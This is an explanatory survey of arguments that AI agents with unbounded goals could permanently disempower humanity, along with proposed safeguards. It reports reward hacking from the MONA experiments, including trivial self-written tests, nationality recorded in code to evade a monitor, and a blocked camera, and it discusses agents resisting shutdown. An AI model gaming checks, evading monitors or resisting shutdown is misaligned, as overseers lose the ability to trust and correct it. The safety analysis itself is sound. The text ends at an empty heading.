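# Unbounded Goals and the Permanent Loss of Human Control over the Future

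## The argument and the ideas it uses

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that agents pursuing goals without a stopping point will, given enough time and resources, take control of the future away from humans. The idea belongs to the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-run prospects. Most writing about it concerns artificial intelligence, though parts of the reasoning also apply to companies and states. Opinion on the AI case is badly split. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe a small, vocal group that expects human extinction by default, others who think catastrophe is unlikely but worth guarding against, and sceptics who doubt that the risk is even that large.

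In its long-run form the argument has six steps:

1. Some powerful agents will have unbounded goals.
2. Such agents gain from acquiring resources and keeping their options open.
3. They sacrifice whatever their goals omit.
4. Their share of resources grows with time.
5. People die or lose all influence over what happens.
6. Nobody can reverse the loss.

Step 1 is a forecast of what people will build and what competition will favour. Steps 2 and 3 are claims in decision theory about how goal-directed agents choose. Step 4 is an economic claim. Steps 5 and 6 depend partly on facts about power and partly on what one counts as a loss.

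### Goals and expected utility

Optimisation means choosing actions because they raise some measure. It gets stronger as the agent searches more options or applies more resources. For example, a chess program that compares millions of positions optimises harder than one that compares ten. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps achieve another goal. Most people want relief from pain as a final goal and money as an instrumental one. A goal is unbounded if more resources, time or certainty can always serve it better. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is clearly unbounded, while "make a cup of tea" seems bounded, although the line is harder to draw than it looks.

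Economists describe preferences with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better. Where outcomes are uncertain, an expected utility maximiser multiplies the utility of each outcome *o* by its probability under an action *a*, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Suppose an agent counts one unit of utility per paperclip. Plan A yields 1,000 paperclips for certain. Plan B has a 1 per cent chance of yielding a million and otherwise yields none. Plan B has an expected utility of 10,000, ten times that of plan A, so the agent picks plan B even though it will very probably end up with nothing. The calculation also ignores what plan B does to anybody else, because harm to anything the utility function leaves out doesn't reduce the plan's expected utility.

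In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) gave a reason to expect real agents to choose like this. He appealed to a theorem from economics that an agent can be exploited if it does not behave as if it maximised expected utility. Such an agent can lose resources without gaining anything it values. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller goes round in circles, spending time and energy on every leg without ending up better off. A system able to rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such flaws.

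In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) was less convinced by a closely related argument, that a clever bookmaker could use bets to exploit an agent's incoherent beliefs. An agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, loses little by having incoherent beliefs. Expected utility maximisation is therefore best treated as an ideal that real agents may approach to differing degrees.

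### Where the argument comes from

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the field its best-known example, a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. This one would resist any attempt to change its goal, and it would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Well-meaning programmers could cause this by mistake. Bostrom also described a less remembered failure. A superintelligence might create a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable today but has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing.

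There is an older relative, which the computer scientist Marvin Minsky suggested: a machine with the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, seizes the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. (AI did help to prove the hypothesis, in November 2026, without any such seizure.)

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, describes the general mechanism behind both stories. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Such systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, keep themselves from harm, and acquire resources. His usual example is a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It cannot play without power, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging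 it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he added that the same logic applies to committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. It does not apply to what he called "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, which he thought irrelevant to most real systems.

Bostrom's 2012 paper turned the drives into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that a few instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Alexander Turner and others have since proved theorems in support of it. But Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the thesis relies heavily on the step from power being useful to an agent to the agent pursuing it, which is a further claim. The claim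 that the agent will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is much stronger still. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Step 2 is only the claim that resources are useful, so the rest of the argument has to come from steps 1 and 3. An agent with an unbounded goal never has enough money, and if its goal omits the bank's customers, only the risk of failure holds it back.

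The most careful premise-by-premise version of the argument is a report by a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He asks whether six things will be true by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. With the labels that Thorstad gave them, they are:

- *Possibility.* It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would bring them.
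- *Incentives.* There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
- *Alignment difficulty.* It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
- *Power-seeking.* Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
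- *Disempowerment.* This scales up to the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity.
- *Catastrophe.* That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave the whole chain a probability of about 5 per cent in April 2021 and raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He called the numbers subjective and highly unstable.

His version does not require unbounded goals. A misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its makers intend, is enough if power would help it achieve its goals and it can recognise this. He also aimed to avoid relying on models of utility maximisation. Three of his premises concern whether anyone will build and release dangerous systems, which the six steps compress into step 1. His list has no counterpart to step 4, the growth of a share over time, and it covers step 6 only with the word "permanently". The six steps have no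 deadline, so they depend much more on growth and permanence than his argument does.

*Loss of control*, a recent summary from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, opens with the claim that people will likely build advanced AI systems with long-term goals. This is close to step 1 but weaker, because a long-term goal, such as finishing a cathedral in 2150, can still have an end.

### Intelligence does not fix goals

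Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. It answers a common objection to the paperclip example, that a machine clever enough to take over the world would also see that paperclips are pointless. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Given that definition, the thesis is hard to deny, since a search for good plans can serve any purpose. He allows some exceptions, such as a very simple mind, which may lack the memory for very complex goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which may not stay intelligent for long.

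The thesis also does not require that morality is a matter of taste. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except when they fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. In Carlsmith's example, a program whose goal is to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it gets smarter.

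The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis for planning skill. But they think that a machine would threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence that includes reflecting on its own goals, and that such reflection would push it towards ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have endangered large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way.

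*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a newer objection, that language models take in human values along with human knowledge, because they learn from human argument and because training selects answers that are both correct and acceptable. If so, they would not acquire the knowledge without the values, and the paperclip scenario would not arise.

This is not evidence against the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom stated it, which concerns what is possible in principle. But for systems that learn from human writing, it casts doubt on his remark in the same paper that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. A system's ethical answers to questions are still weaker evidence about its goals than its conduct when it has a great deal to gain. The orthogonality thesis removes one reason for thinking step 1 impossible,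 but it gives step 1 no positive support because it leaves open which goals powerful agents will actually have.

### What it means to lose the future

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-run potential. "Potential" is hard to define. If an AI system ruled the world and could give humanity a splendid future but never would, it is unclear whether humanity would still have the potential for that future. Carlsmith compares this to his own freedom to jump out of a window, which he could do but won't. Defining a catastrophe as any large drop in the expected value of the future would also count bad news, such as the discovery that the universe is much smaller than people had thought. Carlsmith leaves the problem unsolved.

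Step 5 avoids some of this difficulty because it concerns who makes the choices. Human control over the future, in the sense the argument needs, is people's practical ability to shape, challenge and revise the large-scale course of events. Disempowerment is the loss of that ability while people remain alive, and disempowered people could still be comfortable and wealthy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could keep considerable wealth, through capital ownership or a basic income, while their part in economic decisions dwindles. Output might be growing rapidly at the time, and figures for income or life expectancy would not show the change and might well hide it.

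Losing control is also not bad by definition. Carlsmith worries about disempowerment that nobody chose, but he thinks sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be the right path, as long as people take it deliberately and know what they are doing.

### One agent or many

The six steps do not specify how many agents there are. In one version, a single powerful system takes control, probably quickly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of risk "decisive". In the other version, many systems accumulate influence and nobody plans the result, a process that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. Carlsmith compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, which have no power in the world even though no single person or institution rules it. The two versions rely on different steps.

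| Step | One agent takes control | Many systems, no plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unbounded goals | One such agent is enough | No single system needs one, but competition must keep rewarding growth |
| 2. Gain from resources | Needed in a strong form: the agent must find total control worth the attempt | Needed of whatever firms, states and AI systems survive the competition |
| 3. Sacrifice of what goals omit | The agent's own goal leaves people out | Institutions stop serving people once they no longer depend on human work |
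| 4. Growing share | Hardly needed if the takeover is quick | Carries most of the weight |
| 5. Death or loss of influence | Either, perhaps at once | Influence goes first; extinction may follow |
| 6. No reversal | The winner has a reason to guard its position | Nobody need guard the outcome, so people must have lost every means of changing it |

The single-agent version makes strong assumptions about how easy a takeover would be. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict little, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly observes that classic analyses rely heavily on AI systems being able to take over the world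 very easily and by many routes. Without that assumption, the choice whether to try is much less clear-cut. The instrumental reasoning is therefore most reliable when takeover is already assumed to be easy.

The version with many systems doesn't require such lopsided power, but it does require a long, steady process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share. Bostrom noted, however, that an agent with rivals of similar strength may not find expansion worthwhile, for instance because others already hold the resources. In Kasirzadeh's gradual scenario, small disruptions wear down institutions until a modest shock causes an unrecoverable collapse, so people could lose control of the future without any agent gaining it.

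### What time adds

Time can turn a small advantage into a large one. Suppose a group of agents starts with 1 per cent of the world's resources and grows by 5 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. The group holds half of everything after about 239 years and 99 per cent after about 478. At the halfway mark everyone else is more than a thousand times richer than at the start, so people's wealth can rise while their influence falls. If the two growth rates are equal, the group still has only 1 per cent after a million years. The calculation assumes that the gap in growth lasts for centuries despite taxes, imitation, political resistance and any physical limit on growth, and that assumption needs an argument.

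Time can also turn a small yearly risk into a likely event. Write *p*<sub>t</sub> for the chance that control is lost in year *t*, given that people still had it when the year began. The chance of losing it within *T* years is

$$P(T) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - p_t)$$

A constant risk of 1 per cent a year gives a 63 per cent chance of permanently losing control within a century and a 95 per cent chance within three. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a twentieth each year, the total chance never passes about 18 per cent. If every yearly risk is below 100 per cent, the total chance approaches 100 per cent only if the yearly risks add up to infinity, which they don't if they shrink too quickly.

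The yearly risk could move in either direction. Carlsmith points out that societies react to accidents, as several countries did when they cut back nuclear power, and a world that learned this way would lower the yearly risk. He also expects more capable systems to be better at foreseeing which grabs for power people would catch, so warnings could become rarer while the danger remained. The formula gives only the chance that control is lost at least once. If people can regain control, as citizens have sometimes done by removing dictatorships, even a near-certain loss at some point need not be permanent.

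## What makes a goal unbounded, and whether it can be limited

"Make a cup of tea" looks like a bounded goal, because one cup is enough. But the request gives no time at which the job is over. It doesn't say how much of the world a robot may rearrange to get the tea, or how sure the robot must be that the cup really holds tea. People fill these gaps without noticing. For an expected utility maximiser, each gap is a place where more resources could still help, so a goal can lack a stopping point in any of four ways:

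- *Amount.* More is always better. Misers want money in this way, and an advertising system may have the goal of getting as many clicks as possible.
- *Time.* There is no end date. A museum's curators may care about a single painting, but they mean to preserve it next year and every year after that. An AI agent with the job of keeping a website online is in the same position.
- *Scope.* The whole world counts. Weeding a garden ends at the fence, whereas eradicating smallpox meant getting rid of every case anywhere. Deleting a leaked file from one server is a local job, and deleting every copy on the internet is a global one.
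- *Certainty.* The agent can always make success a little surer. Someone who has locked the front door can go back and check it, and an AI system that has written a program can run another million tests.

A goal can be limited in one respect and unlimited in another. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an agent that wants only to keep one button pressed for as long as possible. The agent would still gain from building a fortress around the button and storing energy to maintain the fortress. For any plan that keeps the button pressed with probability 0.999, there is another that reaches 0.9999 by using up one more star. The entry's general test is whether, for each plan, there is a better plan that uses one joule more. If there is, the agent has reason to use every joule it can reach, however modest its goal sounds.

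### Caps and the problem of certainty

The obvious remedy for an unlimited amount is a capped utility function, which stops rising once there is enough. If *n* is the number of paperclips, a cap at 1,000 gives

$$U(n) = \min(n,\ 1000)$$

The cap alone stops the agent from taking some gambles. The uncapped agent in the previous section preferred a 1 per cent chance of a million paperclips to a certain 1,000. With the cap, the certain option scores 1,000 and the gamble scores only 10.

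A cap on the goal does not limit the resources an agent may use to become more certain that it has reached the cap. Suppose an agent wants one million paperclips, as in an example of Bostrom's, and gets a utility of 1 if at least a million exist and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the probability that it has succeeded. If it makes the paperclips, counts them once and is 99 per cent sure of the total, better sensors and a second count could make it 99.99 per cent sure, raising its expected utility from 0.99 to 0.9999. The gain is small, but the agent gives up nothing to get it, because it has no other use for the factory, the electricity grid or the planet. In 2012 Bostrom made the same point about an agent that wants 32 paperclips. Each round of tests brings a much smaller benefit than the one before, but the agent keeps testing, and keeps acquiring resources for the tests, as long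 as no other action has a higher expected utility.

So the agent eventually stops checking if each check lowers its utility. Suppose each round removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt but lowers utility by 0.001, because the agent also cares a little about saving electricity. Raising its confidence from 0.99 to 0.999 gains 0.009, so it runs that round. Going on to 0.9999 would gain only 0.0009, so it stops. People leave for work after trying the door once for roughly the same reason. But the penalty has to be large enough. At a billionth of a unit per round, the agent would run seven rounds, and if each round took ten times as much hardware as the one before, the seventh would take a million times as much as the first. The penalty also has to cover what other people lose, because an agent that only wants to avoid paying for electricity might steal it.

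A deadline also helps limit a goal. If the goal is to have a million paperclips at midnight, nothing the agent does after midnight can change whether it succeeded. An agent that cares about whether it succeeded, and not about how confident it is afterward, then has no reason to continue. Until midnight, it still has reason to make success more certain.

### Settling for enough

The agent with the cap is still a maximiser, since it looks for the plan with the highest chance of reaching the cap. A satisficer, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, instead sets a threshold and takes the first plan it finds that meets it. If the threshold is a 99 per cent chance of making a million paperclips, the satisficer has no reason to raise that chance to 99.99 per cent.

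Such an agent may well stop, but it has no reason to avoid an extreme plan that it happens to find first. Buying or seizing a paperclip factory would meet the threshold. If a hundred plans are good enough and five of them involve seizing something, an agent that picks at random has a 5 per cent chance of choosing one of those five. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also notes that building a maximiser to do the job can be an extremely effective way of meeting a threshold, so a satisficer might do that.

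*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) takes a similar approach. Its agent aims to bring several expected totals to a desired level and gets no credit for pushing any of them higher. This removes the incentive to achieve more or to make success more certain. However, many policies may reach the same level, so a designer still needs a way to choose the harmless ones.

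### Deadlines and discounting

A designer can limit a goal in time by setting a deadline, after which nothing counts, or by discounting. A discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies rewards for each step they lie in the future, so a reward *t* steps away counts γ<sup>t</sup> times as much as the same reward now. The weights on all the steps add up to

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

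This sum is the agent's effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999, so a seemingly small change in γ makes the horizon a hundred times longer. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but progressively less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35 per cent of its face value, and one fifty steps away for about half a per cent. The horizon's length in days depends on how long each step lasts.

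Far-sightedness matters for the wider argument. Turner and colleagues, in a passage that Thorstad quotes, conjectured that when γ is close to 1 the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around. It would be convenient if a lower γ simply brought expansion to an end at some point, but Bostrom showed in a footnote that it does not. Suppose that launching a space probe costs *c* and brings back resources worth *r* after *d* steps. Seen from today, a launch at time *t* is worth

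$$\gamma^{t}\,(\gamma^{d} r - c)$$

Discounting shrinks distant costs along with distant benefits, so the launch date affects the size of the net benefit but not whether it is positive. If a launch is worthwhile now, a launch in 100 million years on the same terms is also worthwhile.

Discounting can still stop the first launch. Suppose the probe returns a thousand times the resources spent on it after 100 steps. An agent with γ = 0.999 values that return at about 905 times the resources spent, so it launches the probe. An agent with γ = 0.9 values the return at less than 3 per cent of the resources spent, so it does not. A low γ therefore discourages projects with slow returns, but offers much less protection against actions with immediate returns.

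An agent with a short deadline can still cause permanent effects, because the deadline limits only which consequences it counts. For example, an agent with one hour to free up space on a company's servers could delete the only copy of an archive. People would miss the archive only after the hour was up, so the agent would not count the loss. Because the agent ignores everything after its deadline, it has no reason to plan a takeover over many years, but it also has no reason to avoid causing damage next week.

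Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to keep the benefits of short-sightedness while bringing concern for the future back in from outside. They work at Google DeepMind, and their subject is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Ordinarily, training credits each action with the rewards that come later, so the system can learn long plans that nobody understands. In MONA it credits each action only with its own immediate reward. This amounts to γ = 0, an effective horizon of one step. The immediate reward has two parts, however:

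$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

The first part, *r*<sup>I</sup>, is the ordinary reward for the action. The second, *r*<sup>A</sup>, is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without waiting for the result. The system can therefore learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

The experiments with MONA used tasks where cheating takes at least two steps. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and its reward depended on passing its own tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same answer, so almost any program could pass them. Its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were much better. In another task, a model assessed loan applications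 while a monitor checked its notes for any mention of the applicant's nationality, which affected how loans performed. Ordinary training taught the model to record nationality in coded terms, and MONA didn't. In a third task, set in a simple simulated world, the ordinary agent learned to block a camera so that it could score twice for one job.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or later rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step. If approval depends on observed results, schemes that span several steps can return, and a system that has picked up long-term aims in some other way may pursue them anyway. The method also limits performance, because the system will not learn brilliant strategies that the overseer cannot follow. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the AI systems of early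 2025, because the harm those systems could do was limited.

A system that only answers questions can have an unbounded goal, even though it has no obvious use for power. If its goal is to minimise its *future* prediction errors, with no limit in time, it gains from making the world more predictable and from steering users towards questions with easy answers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on the path to superintelligence, accepts that short-sighted systems could to some degree avoid seeking resources and self-preservation.

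Another proposal, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, leaves the agent's working life open-ended but removes its interest in how long that life is. The proposal responds to a theorem of Thornley's, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. According to the theorem, under some fairly standard assumptions about choice, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed. Thornley therefore proposes an agent that has preferences only between courses of events of the same length.

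Suppose an agent makes ten paperclips an hour and will run for either one hour or five, with equal probability. It can spend one paperclip to disable its shutdown button, which guarantees the full five hours. An ordinary maximiser disables the button because a certain 49 paperclips is better than an average of 30. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each run length. Disabling the button would leave it one paperclip worse off at either length, so it declines.

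Thorstad objects that designs of this kind carry a high "safety tax", or loss of performance. Some of that loss would arise because an agent that uses no resources to avoid a deliberate shutdown will also use none on a backup battery, even when its owners would want one. Thorstad thinks researchers should find out how much AI systems would resist shutdown before judging whether the loss is justified.

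### Limiting how hard the agent searches

All these limits change the agent's goal. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed limiting how hard it optimises instead. In one of her examples, a maximiser tasked with making money on the stock market has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, the quantiliser, starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take in the situation, weighted by how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random according to the weights. With *q* = 1 it imitates people. As *q* shrinks towards 0 it approaches a maximiser that is limited to actions a person might conceivably take.

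The safety guarantee follows in two lines. Write *D*(*a*) for the probability of an action under the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) for its probability under the quantiliser. The quantiliser throws away all but a fraction *q* of the distribution and scales up what is left, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. For any harm *c*(*a*) that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

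If ordinary actions cause an average of £10 of damage, an agent that picks from the best tenth causes at most £100 on average, and one that picks from the best hundredth at most £1,000. Suppose one ordinary plan in a trillion involves taking over a power grid to recount some paperclips. An agent that picks from the best hundredth (*q* = 0.01) has at most a one in ten billion chance of choosing such a plan, even if its designer never thought of power grids. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, but an agent that searched as hard as possible for apples that score well on a flawed measure of quality might end up choosing among nothing but bad ones.

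Quantilising also partly answers the worry about satisficers. A satisficer might build a maximiser because that is a good way to meet a threshold, but a quantiliser has to choose at random from the better half of what people usually do, and a maximiser isn't a good way to do that. MIRI notes that if people hardly ever hand their decisions to a maximiser, a quantiliser will rarely do so either.

The same inequality also limits how often the agent takes exceptionally good actions, which lowers its performance. The loss is small when ordinary actions score evenly between 0 and 100, since picking from the best tenth gives an average of 95 and picking from the best hundredth gives 99.5. But if the task is to find a cure, and only one ordinary research plan in a million would find it, an agent with *q* = 0.01 succeeds at most once in 10,000 attempts. To make success likely, the designer has to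 lower *q* to around a millionth, and then the agent may also be up to a million times as likely as a person to do something disastrous. Quantilisers therefore work best when ordinary competence is nearly enough, and are less suited to the tasks for which people most want superhuman help.

The guarantee is also weaker for a long series of choices. An agent that picks from the best tenth of actions ten times in a row can make a particular sequence up to ten billion times as likely, even if each action looks unremarkable. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and depend strongly on the base distribution. If 1 per cent of ordinary conduct in some field leads to disaster, then *q* = 0.01 guarantees nothing, because the upper limit on the chance of disaster is 100 times 1 per cent, which is 100 per cent. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trustworthy distribution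 would come from.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee for overall performance also needs a ceiling on how much *good* the agent's score leaves out. Without one, ordinary actions might be acceptable on average only because rare, very valuable actions make up for common harmful ones, and a quantiliser could discard the valuable actions and keep the harmful ones. In that case only plain imitation has a guarantee.

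He also ran quantilisers in three small simulations. In one, a car had to get out of a valley, but its score rewarded it for being far to the right, so a maximiser parked on the right-hand hill and never reached the finish. In another, a hopping robot had to move forward, but its score rewarded leaning, so a maximiser leaned over and fell. In a pinball game, a maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers for ever. Quantilisers did better than the maximisers in all three. Compared with plain imitation of human players, they did clearly better in the hopping task and slightly worse in the other two, including pinball, the only task in which the theory guaranteed anything. These are toy problems, and they support the modest claim that a little optimisation can be better than a lot when the score is wrong.

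Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) questions whether optimising less strongly is a worthwhile safeguard, because it would limit all of an agent's planning and execution and the expected loss of performance is too large. The paper is more favourable to short-sighted training of the MONA type, which need not reduce performance over short periods. Giving up strict maximisation also may not remove the tendency to seek power. Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends his results on power-seeking to a set of decision rules that includes quantilisers.

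### Penalties on side effects

Bostrom explains that giving an agent a goal about one small place does not by itself limit the scope of its actions. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could still use the rest of the cosmos, both to run computers that work out better ways of using the planet and to build ever stronger defences around it. Self-copying probes would let it collect the extra resources with little effort, so even tiny benefits would justify collecting them. A limit on scope therefore has to apply to the resources the agent uses and the area it affects.

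The usual way to do this is to subtract a penalty for changing the world:

$$U'(a) = U(a) - \lambda\, d(a)$$

Here *d*(*a*) measures how far the world would end up from some baseline, and λ sets how much this matters. Suppose that an honest plan for doing a task is worth 10 units and has side effects of 2, while an extreme plan is worth 100 and has side effects of 50. If λ is below about 1.9, the agent chooses the extreme plan. If λ is above 5, the agent does nothing, since even the honest plan scores less than zero. For values in between, it chooses the honest plan. But if the honest plan had side effects of 6, no value of λ would lead the agent to choose it, because the agent would choose the extreme plan when λ is below 2 and do nothing when λ is above 2.

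Choosing the baseline is harder than choosing λ. Consider a medical system that treats a patient who would otherwise die.

- *The world as it was at the start.* Every later change now counts against the agent, including changes it had no part in. It gains by stopping other people from building houses or having children, so a rule for keeping out of the way becomes a reason to take control.
- *The world as it would have been if the agent had never acted.* Other people's doings no longer count. But in that world the patient is dead, so everything the patient does after recovering counts as a side effect. The agent has a reason to collect its reward for the cure and then cancel the consequences.
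- *The world as it would be if the agent did nothing from this moment on.* The agent no longer gains by undoing its own good work. But any harm it has already set in motion is now part of the baseline. Unless the penalty for lighting a fuse already included the explosion, the agent has no reason to put the fuse out.

How distance is measured also matters, because a count of displaced atoms would rate a sandstorm as worse than a coup. Turner and colleagues have proposed instead measuring how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. A sudden gain in power then counts as a large side effect, even if nothing visible has happened yet.

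Arbital claims that most goals favour acquiring resources. It makes an exception for low-impact agents, but only if their goals can also be satisfied within a limited region and time and with limited effort, so an impact penalty alone isn't enough. Engineers would have to build in all of these features deliberately, and where they failed, the agent would default to acquiring resources. Single patches are also unreliable, because a capable agent looks for the nearest plan that the patch doesn't forbid. For example, an agent required to have an off-switch might build a helper without one.

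Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe an agent that tries to increase people's power to pursue a wide variety of goals, rather than to leave the world alone. It "softly" maximises a total measure of that power, which penalises inequality and risk. They cautiously judge that this may be safer than giving an agent a direct goal. The agent's goal still covers all of humanity and the long term, so it is unbounded in scope and nearly so in time. Its safety depends on whether the measure captures what people can really do, rather than on a limit to the goal.

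### Agents that avoid risk

The most developed recent proposal goes back to the cap on amount and tries to turn the problem of certainty to people's advantage. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, suggest training AI systems so that money, computing power and other resources have steeply diminishing value for them. Then, if a system turns out to be misaligned, people can afford to pay it not to rebel. Their preferred utility function for wealth *w* in dollars is

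$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

The utility function rises quickly and then flattens out just below 1. With α = 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.63 and $1,000 has a utility of 0.99995, so acquiring the rest of the universe would add almost nothing.

Suppose that a system thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning it the universe and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. With the capped function, rebellion is worth 0.5. Suppose the system also thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it *x* dollars. The promise is worth more than the rebellion when

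$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5$$

and about $394 is enough. Spread over time, with the system discounting future payments at 10 per cent a year, this is a wage of around ten cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying much more, to leave room for error.

An agent like this cares far more about the chance of getting something than about how much it gets, and if α is too high, it will steal. Suppose it can choose between a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 and a 51 per cent chance of an honest $394. With α = 0.01, the theft is worth about 0.09 and the honest payment 0.50, so the agent chooses the payment. With α = 1, the theft is worth 0.99 and the payment only 0.51, so the agent steals. There is plenty of room to lower α. Even if it were ten thousand times smaller than 0.01, the agent's cooperation would cost about $3.94 million, which could be a bargain for superhuman work.

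Even so, the arrangement works only while the system thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. If it is 99.9 per cent sure of winning and 99 per cent sure of being paid, no sum will be enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but answer that weaker systems will come first, will be less sure of winning, and could be paid to reveal their real goals and help make later systems safe. This is a plan for a period of transition, and it assumes that people use the period well. An argument about the long run must also cover later systems that are nearly certain to win.

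Two other objections are that a cautious system might take over to prevent a catastrophe, or to protect its goals from everyone else's unpredictable behaviour. Thornley and MacAskill reply to the first that the system would care almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing one, and a reliable wage would let it soften one. They reply to the second that slightly higher pay would outweigh the appeal of a more predictable world. But they advise against combining this kind of caution with an unrestricted goal of maximising welfare, because a system with both might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something worse.

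Preferring $394 to a slightly smaller chance of the universe is consistent. Even a clever agent with this utility function would have no inconsistency to correct, unlike Omohundro's circling traveller.

The first experiments on whether training can produce the attitude have had mixed results. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports that a small language model learned to avoid risk in gambles with low stakes. Thornley and MacAskill say this risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high stakes. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if they always had the description in front of them. The intended character takes a sure $40 over an even chance of $100, but takes a 75 per cent chance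 of $600 over a sure $5.

When the form of the questions changed, for instance by hiding the gamble inside a larger piece of work, the best versions of two models made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time. Versions trained directly on the original question format did so between 46 and 57 per cent of the time. For the other two models, the direct methods worked as well or better, but one of these models became too cautious and turned down favourable gambles in every test of whether it had learned the right degree of caution. Training a limit on amount also made all four models prefer immediate rewards more strongly.

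None of these experiments gives a model a real chance of taking over the world, and no experiment safely could. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, which would show whether a model stays cautious when the stakes rise a hundredfold. They admit that even this is very far from a genuine opportunity for world domination.

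## Whether AI systems come to have unbounded goals

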